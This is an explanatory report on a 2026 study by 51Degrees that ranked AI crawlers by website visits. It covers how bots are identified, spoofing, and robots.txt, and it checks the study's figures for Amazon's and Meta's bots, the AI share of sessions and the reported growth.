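# The 2026 study that found Amazon and Meta sent the most AI bots to websites

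## What is an AI bot, and how does a website know that one has visited?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) products use programs called AI bots to collect web pages. In September 2026, the British data company 51Degrees reported that Amazon's and Meta's bots made most of the AI bot visits to the websites it monitors, and about 7% of all visits to those sites (Brooker, *Amazon and Meta AI bots account for most website visits*, 2026). The meaning of both figures depends on how a website tells a bot from a person and what it counts as one visit.

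### One visit, step by step

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically and copies what it finds. An AI bot is a crawler or other automated visitor that collects pages for an AI system. Its visit starts the same way as a person's, when a "client" (the bot or the person's browser) requests a page from the server, the computer that holds the website.

Amazonbot, Amazon's main declared crawler, usually finds pages through links on other sites, sitemaps (lists of a site's pages that its owner publishes) and lists of starting addresses, according to the directory entry *What is Amazonbot?* from Known Agents, a company that tracks bot traffic. The crawler then sends the server a separate request for each page or file.

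The request comes with an IP address and, normally, a user agent. The IP address is the number of the network connection that the server must reply to. The user agent is a line of text that names the visiting program. Amazon publishes an example of Amazonbot's user agent, and nearly all of it is text that ordinary browsers also send. It begins with "Mozilla/5.0" and ends with version numbers for Chrome and Safari. A short token in the middle, "Amazonbot/0.1", identifies the bot. Software that counts bots searches for tokens like this because the text around them varies. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for Amazonbot* gives a different user agent for the same bot, which resembles that of an old Safari browser on a Mac and has the token at the very end. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) recorded the user agents that bots sent to its test sites. Meta's main AI crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent,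 sent little more than its name and a link to Meta's documentation. One of Googlebot's user agents described an Android phone running Chrome before the word "Googlebot" appeared.

The server sends the page. The crawler saves a copy, finds the links in it and requests the pages they lead to. By repeating these steps, it can work through an entire site.

For each request the server also adds a line to its log, a running text file. Here is an invented line, with a shortened user agent:

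```
203.0.113.7 - - [29/May/2026:10:15:32 +0000] "GET /news/bridge.html HTTP/1.1" 200 18432 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; Amazonbot/0.1)"
```

Everything up to the number 18432 follows the Common Log Format. Apache, a project that makes web server software, documents this format, and many other servers can produce it. KeyCDN, a content delivery company, explains each field. The line's last two fields belong to an extension, which Debian's *Combined Log Format* describes.

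| Part of the line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 203.0.113.7 | The IP address that sent the request |
| - - | Places for the visitor's identity and login name; a hyphen means the server has neither |
| [29/May/2026:10:15:32 +0000] | The time at which the server received the request |
| "GET /news/bridge.html HTTP/1.1" | The request itself: the method (GET, for fetching something), the page, and the version of the web protocol |
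| 200 | The status code; 200 means that the server delivered the page |
| 18432 | The size of the page in bytes |
| "-" | The referer (the standard's own spelling): the page that the visitor came from, here unknown |
| "Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; Amazonbot/0.1)" | The user agent |

If Amazonbot reads 500 pages, it leaves 500 such lines.

Many sites put a content delivery network between themselves and their visitors, and that network keeps records of the visits. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, used such records to study bot visits to their company's site, Glasp. Cloudflare, which runs the network, provided counts per minute, or per second for visits by AI assistants, broken down by page, user agent, network and status code. Cloudflare keeps these counts for about a week, so any data not collected in that time would have been lost.

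Site owners often count visitors by another method, a small script in each page that reports back when a browser runs it. This method can miss crawlers entirely. For *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), researchers ran three widely used crawling programs, Scrapy, Heritrix and Apache Nutch, 30 times each against a test site. The server recorded all 90 crawls, but the script recorded none of them because the three programs don't run JavaScript, the language of such scripts. The AI agents in the same experiments did trigger the script. An owner who relies only on a script-based counter may therefore see some AI visitors and miss the bulk crawlers.

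### What the bots collect pages for

Akamai, another content delivery company, sorts AI bots into three kinds by purpose, and OpenAI runs a separate bot for each.

OpenAI's training crawler is GPTBot. A training crawler gathers large numbers of pages for AI models to learn from. If a site refuses GPTBot, OpenAI treats this as a sign that it should not train its models on that site's content. Blocking a crawler does not affect the pages it has already taken, as Known Agents points out about Amazonbot.

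OAI-SearchBot is an AI search crawler that builds an index, which ChatGPT's search feature later uses to answer questions. A site that blocks the crawler won't appear in those answers, though ChatGPT can still show a plain link to the site.

ChatGPT-User is a fetcher. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, the system may immediately open a web page under the name ChatGPT-User. The timing of these visits depends on when people ask questions, while a training crawler's visits depend on its operator's plans. Amazonbot's traffic, for example, can stay heavy throughout a collection pass and then stop completely.

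The uses behind the three names can overlap. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may crawl it once and use the result for both purposes. Meta uses Meta-ExternalAgent both to train AI models and to index content for its products. A site owner can identify a bot from its user agent, but has to rely on the operator's word for how the page is used afterwards.

Conventional search engines have used crawlers for decades. Microsoft's BingBot, for example, reads pages and builds an index of them, as an AI search crawler does. A conventional search engine then shows a list of links, while an AI search product writes an answer, with or without links to its sources. Benjamin (2026) notes in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* that Google also uses its traditional search bot to gather material for AI, and that outsiders cannot tell which purpose a given visit serves.

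SEO crawlers collect data for people who work on search engine optimisation, which means getting a site to appear higher in search results. AhrefsBot, a large crawler of this type, belongs to the marketing software company Ahrefs. According to *What is AhrefsBot?*, from the Known Agents directory, it crawls constantly to build a database of the links between websites. Known Agents does not expect Ahrefs to train AI models on what it collects. AhrefsBot also supplies data to the search engine Yep.

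There is no official list of AI bots. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) therefore merged four lists and checked the entries by hand, which produced a list of 63 AI user agents. One was CCBot, whose operator, Common Crawl, is not an AI company. The study included it because AI companies often use the pages that Common Crawl makes public. Under a stricter definition that excluded CCBot, the measured AI traffic on the same websites would have been lower.

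### Requests and sessions

A request is a call for one page or file. A session is a group of requests that the counting software treats as one visit. The number of requests and the number of sessions are close for a person who reads a couple of pages, but they can differ by hundreds for a crawler.

In one day on a small website, one bot might read 500 pages in a single sweep, while 50 people read two pages each. For simplicity, this example counts each page as one request.

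| Unit | Bot | People | Bot's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| Sessions | 1 | 50 | 2% |

One machine makes most of the site's requests but accounts for only one session, and the other sessions are from people. Both counts are correct. An owner worried about server load would want the request count, and someone asking how many visitors came would want the session count.

Unlike the request count, the session count also depends on how the software groups requests, so a bot that reads the same 500 pages can have different shares of the sessions. If the bot reads them in 20 bursts with long pauses between them, and the software starts a new session after each pause, the bot has 20 sessions out of 70, or 29%. The software may also be unable to connect the bot's requests with one another. Websites often recognise a returning browser by a cookie, a small piece of data that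 the browser stores and sends back, but a crawler can discard it, as James Rosewell, the chief executive of 51Degrees, explains in the company's recorded webinar *AI, and what to do about it*. If every request then counts as a new visit, the bot has 500 sessions out of 550, or 91%.

The percentages in 51Degrees' study are shares of sessions. Known Agents told Brooker that Amazonbot fetches "far more pages per visit than a search crawler", so its share of sessions could differ widely from its share of pages read. Some other counts use a third unit, the pageview, which is one opening of one page. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, a running tally of bot traffic on more than 5,000 websites, counts pageviews, so its percentages can differ from those of a session-based study even if both are correct.

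### What robots.txt is

A website can state in a public file, robots.txt, which crawlers may visit which of its pages. The idea came from Martijn Koster after crawlers overwhelmed his website in 1994, according to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a paper for a workshop on controlling AI's use of web content. Search engines adopted it, and it remained an informal convention until 2022, when it became a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical rules.

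Three lines are enough to refuse one bot:

```
# Amazon's crawler: please stay out
User-agent: Amazonbot
Disallow: /
```

The first line is a comment, which crawlers skip. The second names the bot the rule applies to. In the third, the slash stands for the whole site. An owner who wanted to protect only one directory would write its path instead. Bots that the file does not mention may still visit.

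A crawler that follows the convention reads this file, or a saved copy of it, before requesting pages. Amazon's crawlers may use a copy up to 30 days old, though Amazon expects changes to take effect within about a day. Amazon's crawlers also look for a separate file on each host, so the file on a site's main address does not cover a shop or blog on a subdomain. Reading the file is also a request and leaves its own line in the log. OpenAI sometimes adds a marker to the user agent for these requests so that site owners can tell them from requests for content.

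The rules in a robots.txt file are requests, and the file cannot enforce them. The IETF's *RFC 9309*, the text of the standard, describes them as rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". Rosewell compares the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

### Checking who really came

Any program can send any user agent. A scraper's owner can have it send Amazonbot's in the hope that websites will treat it better, and their logs will then record the visit under Amazonbot's name. Sending another program's user agent to pass for it is called spoofing.

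The IP address is much harder to fake because the server sends the page to that address, and a visitor that gave a false one would not receive it. Many operators therefore publish the addresses their bots use. To check the invented log line above, the site owner would look for the address in its first field, 203.0.113.7, in Amazon's list for Amazonbot. If the address is there, the visit very probably came from Amazon. If it is missing from an up-to-date list, some other program used Amazonbot's name.

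A website owner has to check a visitor's address against the list for the specific bot, because Amazon keeps separate lists for its training crawler, its search crawler and its fetcher. An address in Amazon's network proves little by itself, since other companies rent Amazon's computers and can run their own crawlers on them. An older version of Meta's crawler page gave a command that lists all the address ranges registered to Meta's network, with a warning that they change often. A match there points to Meta but doesn't show which of its bots visited. Ahrefs also supports a reverse lookup, in which the owner looks up the domain name for an address and checks that it ends in Ahrefs' own domain.

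Few website owners verify bots by hand. Content delivery networks and analytics companies run the checks automatically and flag the visits that pass, and researchers can use those flags. Watanabe and Nakayashiki counted a visit as an assistant's fetch only if the user agent named one of three fetchers and Cloudflare had verified the bot. In four weeks of data, Cloudflare verified no requests under the name Perplexity-User, the fetcher of the AI search company Perplexity. A count by user agent alone would have included any request that carried the name. Some bot operators have also begun to sign their requests cryptographically. 51Degrees regards a signature as proof of who sent the request, and a user agent as only a claim.

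All these checks rely on the name a visitor gives. They can expose a program that falsely calls itself Amazonbot, but they can't detect an AI bot that sends the user agent of an ordinary browser, because it gives no bot name to check. Site owners can still look for indirect signs, such as an address in a data centre or a reading speed no person could manage. However, Rosewell describes the result as a probability, and a stricter filter will also block more human readers.

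## What did the study find, and do its figures fit together?

51Degrees analysed about three billion visits to websites in the year to 29 May 2026 and released its results on 3 September. The websites belong to companies it works with in telecoms, advertising, media, retail, financial services and technology. It identified 72 AI-related bots among the visitors, and Amazonbot and Meta-ExternalAgent were the busiest.

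The results describe 51Degrees' clients, who are not a random sample of the web. If a crawler visits shops' websites more often than banks', for example, its share in the study depends partly on how many shops and banks use 51Degrees.

### The main results

The published figures are either shares or session counts. A share is the proportion of all visits, by people and machines, that a bot made over the year. A session count is the number of visits a bot made on 29 May 2026.

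| Bot | Share of all visits, year to 29 May 2026 | Sessions on 29 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | 4.1% | 6.43 million |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 2.9% | 4.23 million |
| AhrefsBot | 2.3% | 2.17 million |
| BingBot | 1.35% | 1.62 million |
| Anthropic (ClaudeBot) | 0.19% | 288,000 |
| OpenAI (search bot) | 0.09% | 129,000 |

The session counts and AhrefsBot's share come from Brooker, who covered the study for the trade publication Press Gazette. The other shares come from Benjamin, whose ranking leaves out AhrefsBot and so puts Microsoft's BingBot third.

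According to Brooker, Amazonbot and Meta-ExternalAgent made 63% of the sessions from all 72 bots. Adding AhrefsBot and BingBot brings the share to 85%, and the other 68 bots made the remaining 15%. ClaudeBot, the crawler of the AI company Anthropic, ranked seventh on 29 May, and OpenAI's search bot ranked ninth.

Benjamin also puts Google's Gemini at 0.0003% of sessions, which would be about 9,000 visits out of three billion. That figure doesn't cover all of Google's crawling for AI, because the study left out Google's main search crawler.

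Together, AI bots accounted for 13% of sessions, up from 8% a year earlier. 51Degrees' *AI Identification*, a web page advertising the company's bot-detection products, gives the same 13% and dates it to May 2026. The date matters for the arithmetic below because the shares in the table cover a whole year.

### Seven per cent of visits

Amazon's and Meta's AI bots made 4.1% and 2.9% of website visits, 7% in total. They made most of the AI bot visits, but AI bots were a small part of the traffic. Press Gazette's headline, "Amazon and Meta AI bots account for most website visits", misstated the study's finding.

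Out of 1,000 typical visits to these sites, Amazonbot would make 41 and Meta-ExternalAgent 29. At the May level, all AI bots together would make about 130, and the rest would come from people and from bots that 51Degrees did not class as AI-related. The text of Brooker's article, which describes Amazon and Meta as the companies with the most prolific AI bots, is more accurate than its headline.

Two other headlines also need careful reading. Benjamin's says that AI bots account for 13% "of all web traffic", but 51Degrees specifies that the figure is a share of website sessions, "not total traffic". The AI bots' share may well have been higher if counted by page requests. The other headline is MediaPost's *Chatbot Traffic Rises 60% YoY* (2026). Most of the sessions behind it came from crawlers that collect pages in bulk, and one of the largest, AhrefsBot, mainly serves marketers.

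### How large is "most"?

Amazon's and Meta's part of the AI bot visits can be worked out in two ways.

One way uses the session counts. Amazonbot and Meta-ExternalAgent together made 10.66 million sessions. If that was 63% of the AI total, the total was:

10.66 million ÷ 0.63 = 16.9 million

The four busiest bots made 14.45 million sessions, or 85% of the total:

14.45 million ÷ 0.85 = 17.0 million

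The two results agree to within rounding, so both percentages almost certainly come from the 29 May counts, with a total of about 17 million AI sessions. The 63% is therefore a figure for that day, even though 51Degrees drew up its list of 72 bots over the whole year.

The other way uses the shares of all visits. Amazon's and Meta's bots had 7% and all AI bots had 13%:

7 ÷ 13 = 54%

This calculation mixes two periods, because the 7% covers the year and the 13% covers May. AI bots' share of all visits was 8% a year earlier, so its average over the year was probably below 13%. With a lower average, Amazon and Meta would account for a larger part of the AI visits. But the six bots in the table add up to 10.93% of all visits, so the average for all 72 bots can't have been lower than that, and Amazon and Meta accounted for at most 64% of the AI visits.

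The yearly shares put the two companies' bots at between 54% and 64% of AI bot visits, a range that includes the 63% from the session counts. They would have made only half of those visits if AI bots had averaged 14% of all visits over the year, which is more than they reached in May. Both methods therefore support "most", but only the 29 May counts support Brooker's "almost two-thirds".

### Too many sessions for one day

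The session counts do not fit the size of the study. The study covered three billion visits in a year, from people and machines together, which is an average of 8.2 million a day. The counts for 29 May imply 17 million sessions from AI bots alone, about twice that average.

Amazonbot's row has the same problem. Its 4.1% share of 8.2 million visits would be about 340,000 on an average day, but the count for 29 May is 6.43 million, 19 times as many.

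An unusually busy day doesn't explain these figures well. If the 17 million AI sessions were 13% of the total on 29 May, the sites received about 131 million visits that day, as many as they would normally get in 16 days. None of the news reports mentions such a surge.

Dividing each bot's session count by its share gives the total number of sessions at which both figures would be correct.

| Bot | Total sessions implied |
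|---|---|
| Amazonbot | 157 million |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 146 million |
| AhrefsBot | 94 million |
| BingBot | 120 million |
| Anthropic (ClaudeBot) | 152 million |
| OpenAI (search bot) | 143 million |

Four of the six rows imply a total near 150 million, but the AhrefsBot and BingBot rows imply much lower totals. Rounding can't explain the gap. Even if AhrefsBot's true share were 2.25%, the lowest figure that rounds to 2.3%, its row would imply a total of only 96 million. The shares cover a year and the counts cover one day, so they don't have to match. The two bots may have been less active on 29 May than during the rest of the year.

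The total of 150 million is harder to explain because it is 18 times the average number of visits per day. At least one of the published descriptions must be wrong or incomplete, and there are two obvious candidates.

- The counts may cover more than one day. At 8.2 million visits a day, the sites would take about 18 days to receive 150 million. The study's data end on 29 May, so someone may have taken a running total up to that date for a count of that date alone.
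- Three billion may not be the number of visits the sites received in the year. At 150 million a day they would have received about 55 billion, and 51Degrees would have analysed roughly one visit in 18.

51Degrees has not explained the difference. The percentages could still be right in both cases, since an evenly drawn sample of one visit in 18 would give nearly the same shares as the full set. The session counts are less useful. They can show that Amazonbot was about one and a half times as active as Meta-ExternalAgent, but it would be misleading to quote 6.43 million as Amazonbot's daily traffic alongside three billion as everyone's yearly traffic.

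The second table also suggests that OpenAI's surprisingly low figure, 0.09%, is probably the share of its search bot alone. The 129,000 sessions in Brooker's article belong only to that bot, and they match the 0.09% about as well as Amazonbot's sessions match its 4.1%. Benjamin attributes the 0.09% to OpenAI as a company, and suggests that OpenAI may have already collected most of the open web by May 2025. But if the figure covers only the search bot, it leaves out GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and is weak evidence of how much OpenAI collects for training.

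Amazon's and Meta's shares are also for one named bot each. Any visits from their other bots would come on top of the 7%.

### Where the visit records may come from

51Degrees receives records of visits from its clients through a feature called usage sharing. None of the published accounts says whether the study used these records. If it did, that could explain why the totals don't match, and would also affect what the study counted as a visit.

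According to 51Degrees' technical documentation page *Usage Sharing Feature*, the company's software on the client's server records technical details of each page request, such as the user agent, the IP address and the name of the website. If it has already shared the same details within a set period, by default at most 20 minutes, it drops the repeat. Otherwise it adds the record to a batch that it sends to 51Degrees.

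Usage sharing is meant to keep the company's database of devices and browsers up to date. It is on by default. Clients who run the software on their own servers can switch it off, but users of the cloud service cannot, according to 51Degrees' *Usage sharing* (2022). Clients can also share only part of their traffic. *Usage sharing* gives 10% as an example and calls the shared data a "small sample" of real traffic. Three billion records could therefore represent many more visits.

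Under the rule about repeats, each record would be something like a session. Suppose a crawler reads 500 pages of a site in eight minutes from one IP address. The software would send one record and drop the other 499 requests as repeats. If the crawler spread the same requests over 25 addresses, the software would send 25 records, because each new address changes the details. A bot's share would then depend on how many addresses it uses as well as how much it reads, which could explain part of Amazonbot's lead.

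The size of the website would also matter, because the software can keep only a limited number of records. On a busy site, the 20-minute period may therefore become much shorter, and a crawler that stays on the site would produce a new record each time the software discarded its last one.

Sampling could also raise the bots' share. Suppose a site shares a random 10% of its requests, and the software drops repeats only after sampling. A person who reads two pages then has a 19% chance of appearing in the data, while a crawler that reads 500 pages is almost certain to appear. Bots would look more common among the visitors than they were, even if each visitor in the data counted only once.

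There may be an effect in the opposite direction. 51Degrees says that large numbers of requests from a single address are more likely to be bot or test traffic with false details, which it doesn't want in its database. If it removed such traffic before counting, it may have removed some real crawlers too.

These effects are only possibilities. To settle the matter, 51Degrees would need to publish how it collected the visits, how it defined a session and how much of each client's traffic it saw.

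### What grew by 62.5%

The news reports say that AI bot traffic rose by more than 60% in a year, and Benjamin gives the exact figure as 62.5%. It follows directly from the two shares:

13 ÷ 8 = 1.625

So the *share* of sessions that came from AI bots grew by 62.5%. The *number* of AI bot visits grew by the same percentage only if the total number of visits stayed level. Suppose the sites received 100 million visits in the earlier period, of which AI bots made 8 million. The growth in AI visits then depends on what happened to the total:

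| Total visits a year later | AI bot visits (13%) | Growth in AI bot visits |
|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 10.4 million | 30% |
| 100 million | 13 million | 62.5% |
| 120 million | 15.6 million | 95% |

If AI bots still made 8 million visits and the total fell to 61.5 million because fewer people visited, the bots' share would also be 13%, without a single extra AI visit. Human visits may plausibly have fallen for the publishers among 51Degrees' clients. Benjamin cites the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body, which reported steep declines in the number of readers that search engines send to its members' sites. But the study also covers banks, shops and telecoms companies, whose traffic may have changed differently. 51Degrees has not published total visits for the two periods, so the growth in the number of AI visits is unknown.

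The 62.5% figure is also more precise than the data support. If 8% and 13% are rounded to whole numbers, the earlier share could be anywhere from 7.5% to 8.5%, and the later one from 12.5% to 13.5%. The share could then have grown by as little as 47% or as much as 80%.

Changes in 51Degrees' client base could also have some effect. If the company gained several customers whose sites attract many crawlers, the AI share across all its clients would rise even if the share on each site stayed the same.

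Press Gazette rounded the growth in AI bots' share of sessions to 63%. Its article also gives 63% as Amazon and Meta's share of AI sessions on 29 May, which is an unrelated figure.

### Who made the study

James Rosewell founded 51Degrees about fifteen years ago, according to the company's *Our vision*, and is still its chief executive. The company's main business is device detection, which means working out what device and browser sent a web request. It uses similar methods to identify bots, and sells the results to publishers, advertisers and other website owners. It therefore has long experience with the kind of data the study needed.

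51Degrees also has a commercial interest in the findings. Benjamin reports that it released the figures together with a new product for independent publishers, which keeps a list of AI bots up to date and rewrites a site's robots.txt file to match. The 51Degrees page that gives the 13% figure uses the heading "Stop thief!" and offers tools to identify AI bots, block them or direct them to payment terms. The robots.txt tool is available on a free plan, according to 51Degrees' documentation. In October 2026 the company launched another product, Human Confidence, which estimates how likely a visitor is to be a person.

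Rosewell has another interest through Movement for an Open Web, a non-profit he co-founded that campaigns against large technology companies' power over the web. 51Degrees lists the group's founding in late 2020 among its own milestones, and *James Rosewell*, a short AOP profile, describes him as one of the group's directors. The new publisher product can add the group's standard contract for AI companies to a site's robots.txt file. Rosewell told Benjamin that publishers might, in principle, earn a great deal by licensing their content to the companies behind the bots.

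These interests give 51Degrees a reason to present AI bot traffic as large, growing and harmful. That calls for caution about the 13% and 62.5% figures, which both depend on which bots the company chose to count. The interests cast less doubt on the ranking, because 51Degrees had no obvious commercial reason to put Amazon and Meta at the top. Its products would be just as useful to publishers if OpenAI's bots had come first.

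Outsiders cannot check the figures because 51Degrees does not appear to have published a full report. The study came out between 29 July and 16 September 2026, but *Blogs*, the index of 51Degrees' articles, has no entry from that period, and no later entry presents the results. Only the one sentence on the product page and the figures journalists reported are public.

Amazon and Meta don't appear to have responded either, since none of the three news reports includes a reply from them. Both companies could compare the session counts with their own crawling records, which would help show whether 6.43 million and 4.23 million cover one day or several weeks.

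## What did the study count as an AI bot, and what did it miss?

Amazon and Meta made most of the visits from the 72 bots that 51Degrees counted, so the result depends on which bots the company included. The news reports name only a few of them. 51Degrees' product documentation explains how the company classifies crawlers. The company probably used the same classification for the study, but it hasn't said so.

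### How 51Degrees classifies a crawler

51Degrees keeps a catalogue of crawlers and records why each one collects pages. Its staff rely on what the crawler's operator publishes and on their own research. For example, they read Naver's help pages and other sources to classify the South Korean search company's crawlers, according to 51Degrees' *Naver's robots and crawlers*.

51Degrees has eleven labels for these uses, and one crawler can have several.

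| Use | What the crawler collects pages for | AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Training or fine-tuning AI models | Yes |
| Index | An AI system's index or retrieval database | Yes |
| Input | Material for an AI model to draw on when it writes an answer or a search summary | Yes |
| Search | Ordinary search indexes and results | No |
| Discovery | Data on a site's visibility in search, mainly for SEO | No |
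| Analytics | Marketing analysis | No |
| Feed, Preview, Archiving, Monitor, Security | News feeds, link previews, archives, checks that a site is working, and scans for weaknesses | No |

51Degrees marks a whole crawler as AI if it has even one AI use. If a crawler worked almost entirely for ordinary search but also supplied an AI product, all its visits would count as AI visits. 51Degrees marks a crawler as "Unknown" when it can't determine the crawler's purpose. If the study counted only crawlers with a definite AI mark, it left these out.

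51Degrees' *AI Crawler Control* (2024) introduced the AI mark in October 2024, when it covered only crawlers that gather data for AI training. The mark now covers AI search and AI answers too. 51Degrees hasn't said when it widened the mark, or whether it applied the same list of bots to both years of the study.

The wider definition of an AI bot could explain much of the reported growth from 8% to 13% of sessions. BingBot and AhrefsBot, neither of which is mainly a training crawler, together made about 3.65% of all visits. If 51Degrees counted them in the 13% but not the 8%, the share would have risen only to about 9% under an unchanged definition. If it applied its 2026 list to both years, the wider definition had no effect on the growth.

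### BingBot, AhrefsBot and Googlebot

BingBot is probably on the list because of its connection to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Search Engine World describes BingBot as the crawler behind both Copilot and Bing's search results, and under 51Degrees' rule, the connection to Copilot would be enough to count it as an AI bot. Cloudflare and Known Agents, however, both class it as an ordinary search engine crawler.

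AhrefsBot is a less obvious choice. Its work for marketers fits the Discovery label and its work for the search engine Yep fits Search, but neither is an AI use. 51Degrees may have also found an AI use, though no published account identifies one.

The study left out Googlebot, Google's main crawler. Benjamin reports that including it would have skewed the results, because outsiders can't distinguish its crawling for search from its crawling for AI. Brooker says it was left out because the research covered only AI-related bots.

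Neither reason fits easily with the study's decision to include BingBot. Temso's *Yeti*, an entry in a marketing company's bot directory, notes that Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode use Googlebot's index just as Copilot uses BingBot's. An outsider also can't separate the two purposes of a BingBot visit. 51Degrees hasn't explained why it counted Microsoft's crawler and not Google's.

Google has some smaller AI bots with their own names. Known Agents lists one for NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, and another that browses websites on a user's behalf. The study's tiny figure for Gemini may come from bots like these.

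### How much the choice of bots matters

Readers can use the session counts for 29 May to redo the calculation with other lists. Amazonbot and Meta-ExternalAgent made 10.66 million of the roughly 16.9 million sessions counted for that day.

| Bots counted | Total AI sessions | Amazon's and Meta's share |
|---|---|---|
| All 72 | 16.9 million | 63% |
| Without BingBot | 15.3 million | 70% |
| Without AhrefsBot | 14.8 million | 72% |
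| Without either | 13.1 million | 81% |
| All 72, plus Googlebot at 4.4 million sessions | 21.3 million | 50% |

If 51Degrees had used a stricter definition and left out the two crawlers whose main purpose isn't AI, Amazon and Meta's combined share of the AI sessions would have risen to about four-fifths.

Adding Googlebot would instead lower the two companies' share. The share would fall below half if Googlebot made more than about 4.4 million sessions, slightly more than Meta-ExternalAgent made. 51Degrees hasn't published Googlebot's count, but other measurements suggest it could easily be that high.

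With 4.4 million sessions, Googlebot would make up about 21% of the enlarged total. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* reports that Googlebot made 39% of AI and search crawler traffic on Cloudflare's network in July 2025. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026*, which also uses Cloudflare's data, reports that Googlebot made 23.8% of AI crawler requests in the third quarter of 2026, down from 41.9% a year earlier. Amazon and Meta's combined share of the AI sessions in 51Degrees' data would be 48% if Googlebot's share were 23.8%, and 38% if it were 39%.

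These comparisons are rough because Cloudflare counts requests instead of sessions and covers different websites. Still, both figures are above the 21% at which Amazon and Meta lose their majority. Amazon and Meta therefore probably sent most of the AI bots only if Googlebot doesn't count as one.

Amazonbot's first place is a little safer. To overtake it, Googlebot would need more than 6.43 million sessions, or about 28% of the total once those sessions were added. The older Cloudflare figure is above 28%, but the newer one is below it.

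The choice of bots doesn't affect the other main finding, Amazon's and Meta's 7%, because that is a share of all visits, by people and machines. The 13% for all AI bots does depend on which bots are counted. It would be about 9% without BingBot and AhrefsBot, and higher with Googlebot.

### AI visits that the count misses

The study's 72 bots are those that 51Degrees could identify by name. On its product page, 51Degrees says that a user agent identifies the AIs "that want to be identified", and that too many others pretend to be human. In its 2026 blog posts, collected under *bot detection*, the company also describes AI agents that use ordinary browsers and look like people to a website. A count of named bots would treat these visits as human, so the true AI share of sessions would be higher than 13%.

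Nobody has measured how many such visits 51Degrees' clients receive. Emmons (2025) gives an idea of the possible scale in *AI Pulse*. On the network of Akamai, where he works, "evasive scrapers", programs that copy websites while trying to avoid controls, made nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots. Akamai sells protection against these scrapers, and Emmons doesn't say how many of them are run for AI companies. Some may be copying prices for a competitor.

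The study's result could change if even a small proportion of scraper sessions collected pages for AI companies. If scrapers made three times as many sessions as the 72 AI bots, they made about 51 million, based on the 29 May counts. If 9% of those, or roughly 4.5 million, were for AI companies other than Amazon and Meta, the two companies' share of all AI sessions would fall to slightly less than half. If they were for Amazon or Meta instead, that share would be higher than 63%.

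AI companies can also get pages from other firms that collect them, and Emmons writes that many rely on data they don't gather themselves. Benjamin points out that these firms' visits would appear in the study under other bots' names or as human traffic, so the visits made for Amazon could exceed 4.1%. He gives no evidence that Amazon buys pages this way.

Some of the suppliers identify themselves. Known Agents has a category for firms that crawl websites and sell the content to AI systems. Three of these firms' bots, ShapBot, YouBot and KeenableBot, account for 11% of the activity that Known Agents classes as AI training. A website's log shows the supplier's name but not its customers' names, so even a perfect count of bots couldn't show how much content each AI company receives.

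Meta's published share also leaves out its AI search crawler, meta-webindexer. On the sites that Known Agents monitors, that crawler makes almost as many pageviews as Meta-ExternalAgent (1.9% of the total against 2.1%). 51Degrees hasn't said whether meta-webindexer is among its 72 bots.

### Visits under a false name

Spoofing causes the opposite error, because a program that falsely calls itself Amazonbot adds to Amazonbot's count. 51Degrees can check cryptographic signatures, but it says only a handful of AI agents sign their requests. None of the published accounts of the study mentions checking IP addresses.

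In *81.8% of My “AI Assistant” Traffic Was Fake* (June 2026), search consultant Duane Forrester shows how misleading bot names can be. He took two weeks of logs from a website he had just launched and hadn't yet advertised, and picked out the requests that carried the names of well-known bots. A short script then compared each IP address with the list that the bot's operator publishes. The script marked a request as spoofed only if it had the right list and the address wasn't on it. If a list or record was missing, it marked the request as unverifiable.

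| Name in the user agent | Requests | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| AI fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User | 33 | 27 (82%) |
| Googlebot | 799 | 692 (87%) |
| CCBot | 20 | 20 (100%) |
| Perplexity's crawler | 36 | 24 (67%) |

Many of the false fetchers could be identified as fake because they requested files where websites store passwords and settings. Known Agents also reports a widespread campaign in which an attacker impersonates AI bots to search websites for weaknesses.

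The script could classify only four of the 20 CCBot requests as spoofed, and it marked the rest as unverifiable. Forrester then traced the addresses to ordinary rented servers in several countries. He also searched Common Crawl's public index, which had no copy of his site in its three latest crawls. He concluded that all 20 requests were fake. He drew no conclusion about the Perplexity requests, because Perplexity is known to fetch pages from addresses outside its published list.

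Four more requests used the name Google-Extended. They had to be fake, because no crawler has that name. Site owners write it in robots.txt to control how Google uses their pages for AI.

Forrester warns against generalising from 14 days of data on one small site. A new site is likely to have an unusually high proportion of fake requests, because attackers' programs can try any website they find, while real fetchers come only when someone's question leads to it. His site had 27 false fetcher requests and six real ones. On a popular site with 6,000 real ones, the same 27 would be less than half a per cent of the total. He published no results for Amazonbot or Meta-ExternalAgent.

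Known Agents reports much lower figures from its thousands of sites: 0.4% for Googlebot, 0.2% for ChatGPT-User and 0.1% for Meta-ExternalAgent. However, it divides fake pageviews by all pageviews on a site, including those by people, while Forrester divided fake requests by all requests under the same bot name.

Known Agents also publishes each bot's share of all pageviews, which allows a rough conversion. Googlebot has 6.5% of pageviews and false Googlebots have 0.4%:

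0.4 ÷ 6.5 = 6%

So roughly 6% of the pageviews under Googlebot's name are fake, compared with 87% of the requests on Forrester's site. The same calculation gives about 5% for Meta-ExternalAgent. Amazonbot isn't among the 15 most impersonated bots, so fake pageviews under its name are probably no more than about 0.1% of all pageviews. Amazonbot has 1.7% of all pageviews, so probably about 6% or less of its pageviews are fake. Rounding makes all three results imprecise, because a published 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%.

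At these rates, spoofing would barely change the study's result. Amazon and Meta would lose their majority only if about 4.4 million (41%) of the 10.66 million sessions under their bots' names were fake and every other bot's sessions were real.

But the rate could be higher in sessions than in pageviews. A fake Amazonbot that requests one file may count as one session, the same as a real Amazonbot that requests hundreds of pages. If such short visits are common, a study that counts sessions will overstate the activity of bots whose names attackers often use.

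### How counting sessions affects the ranking

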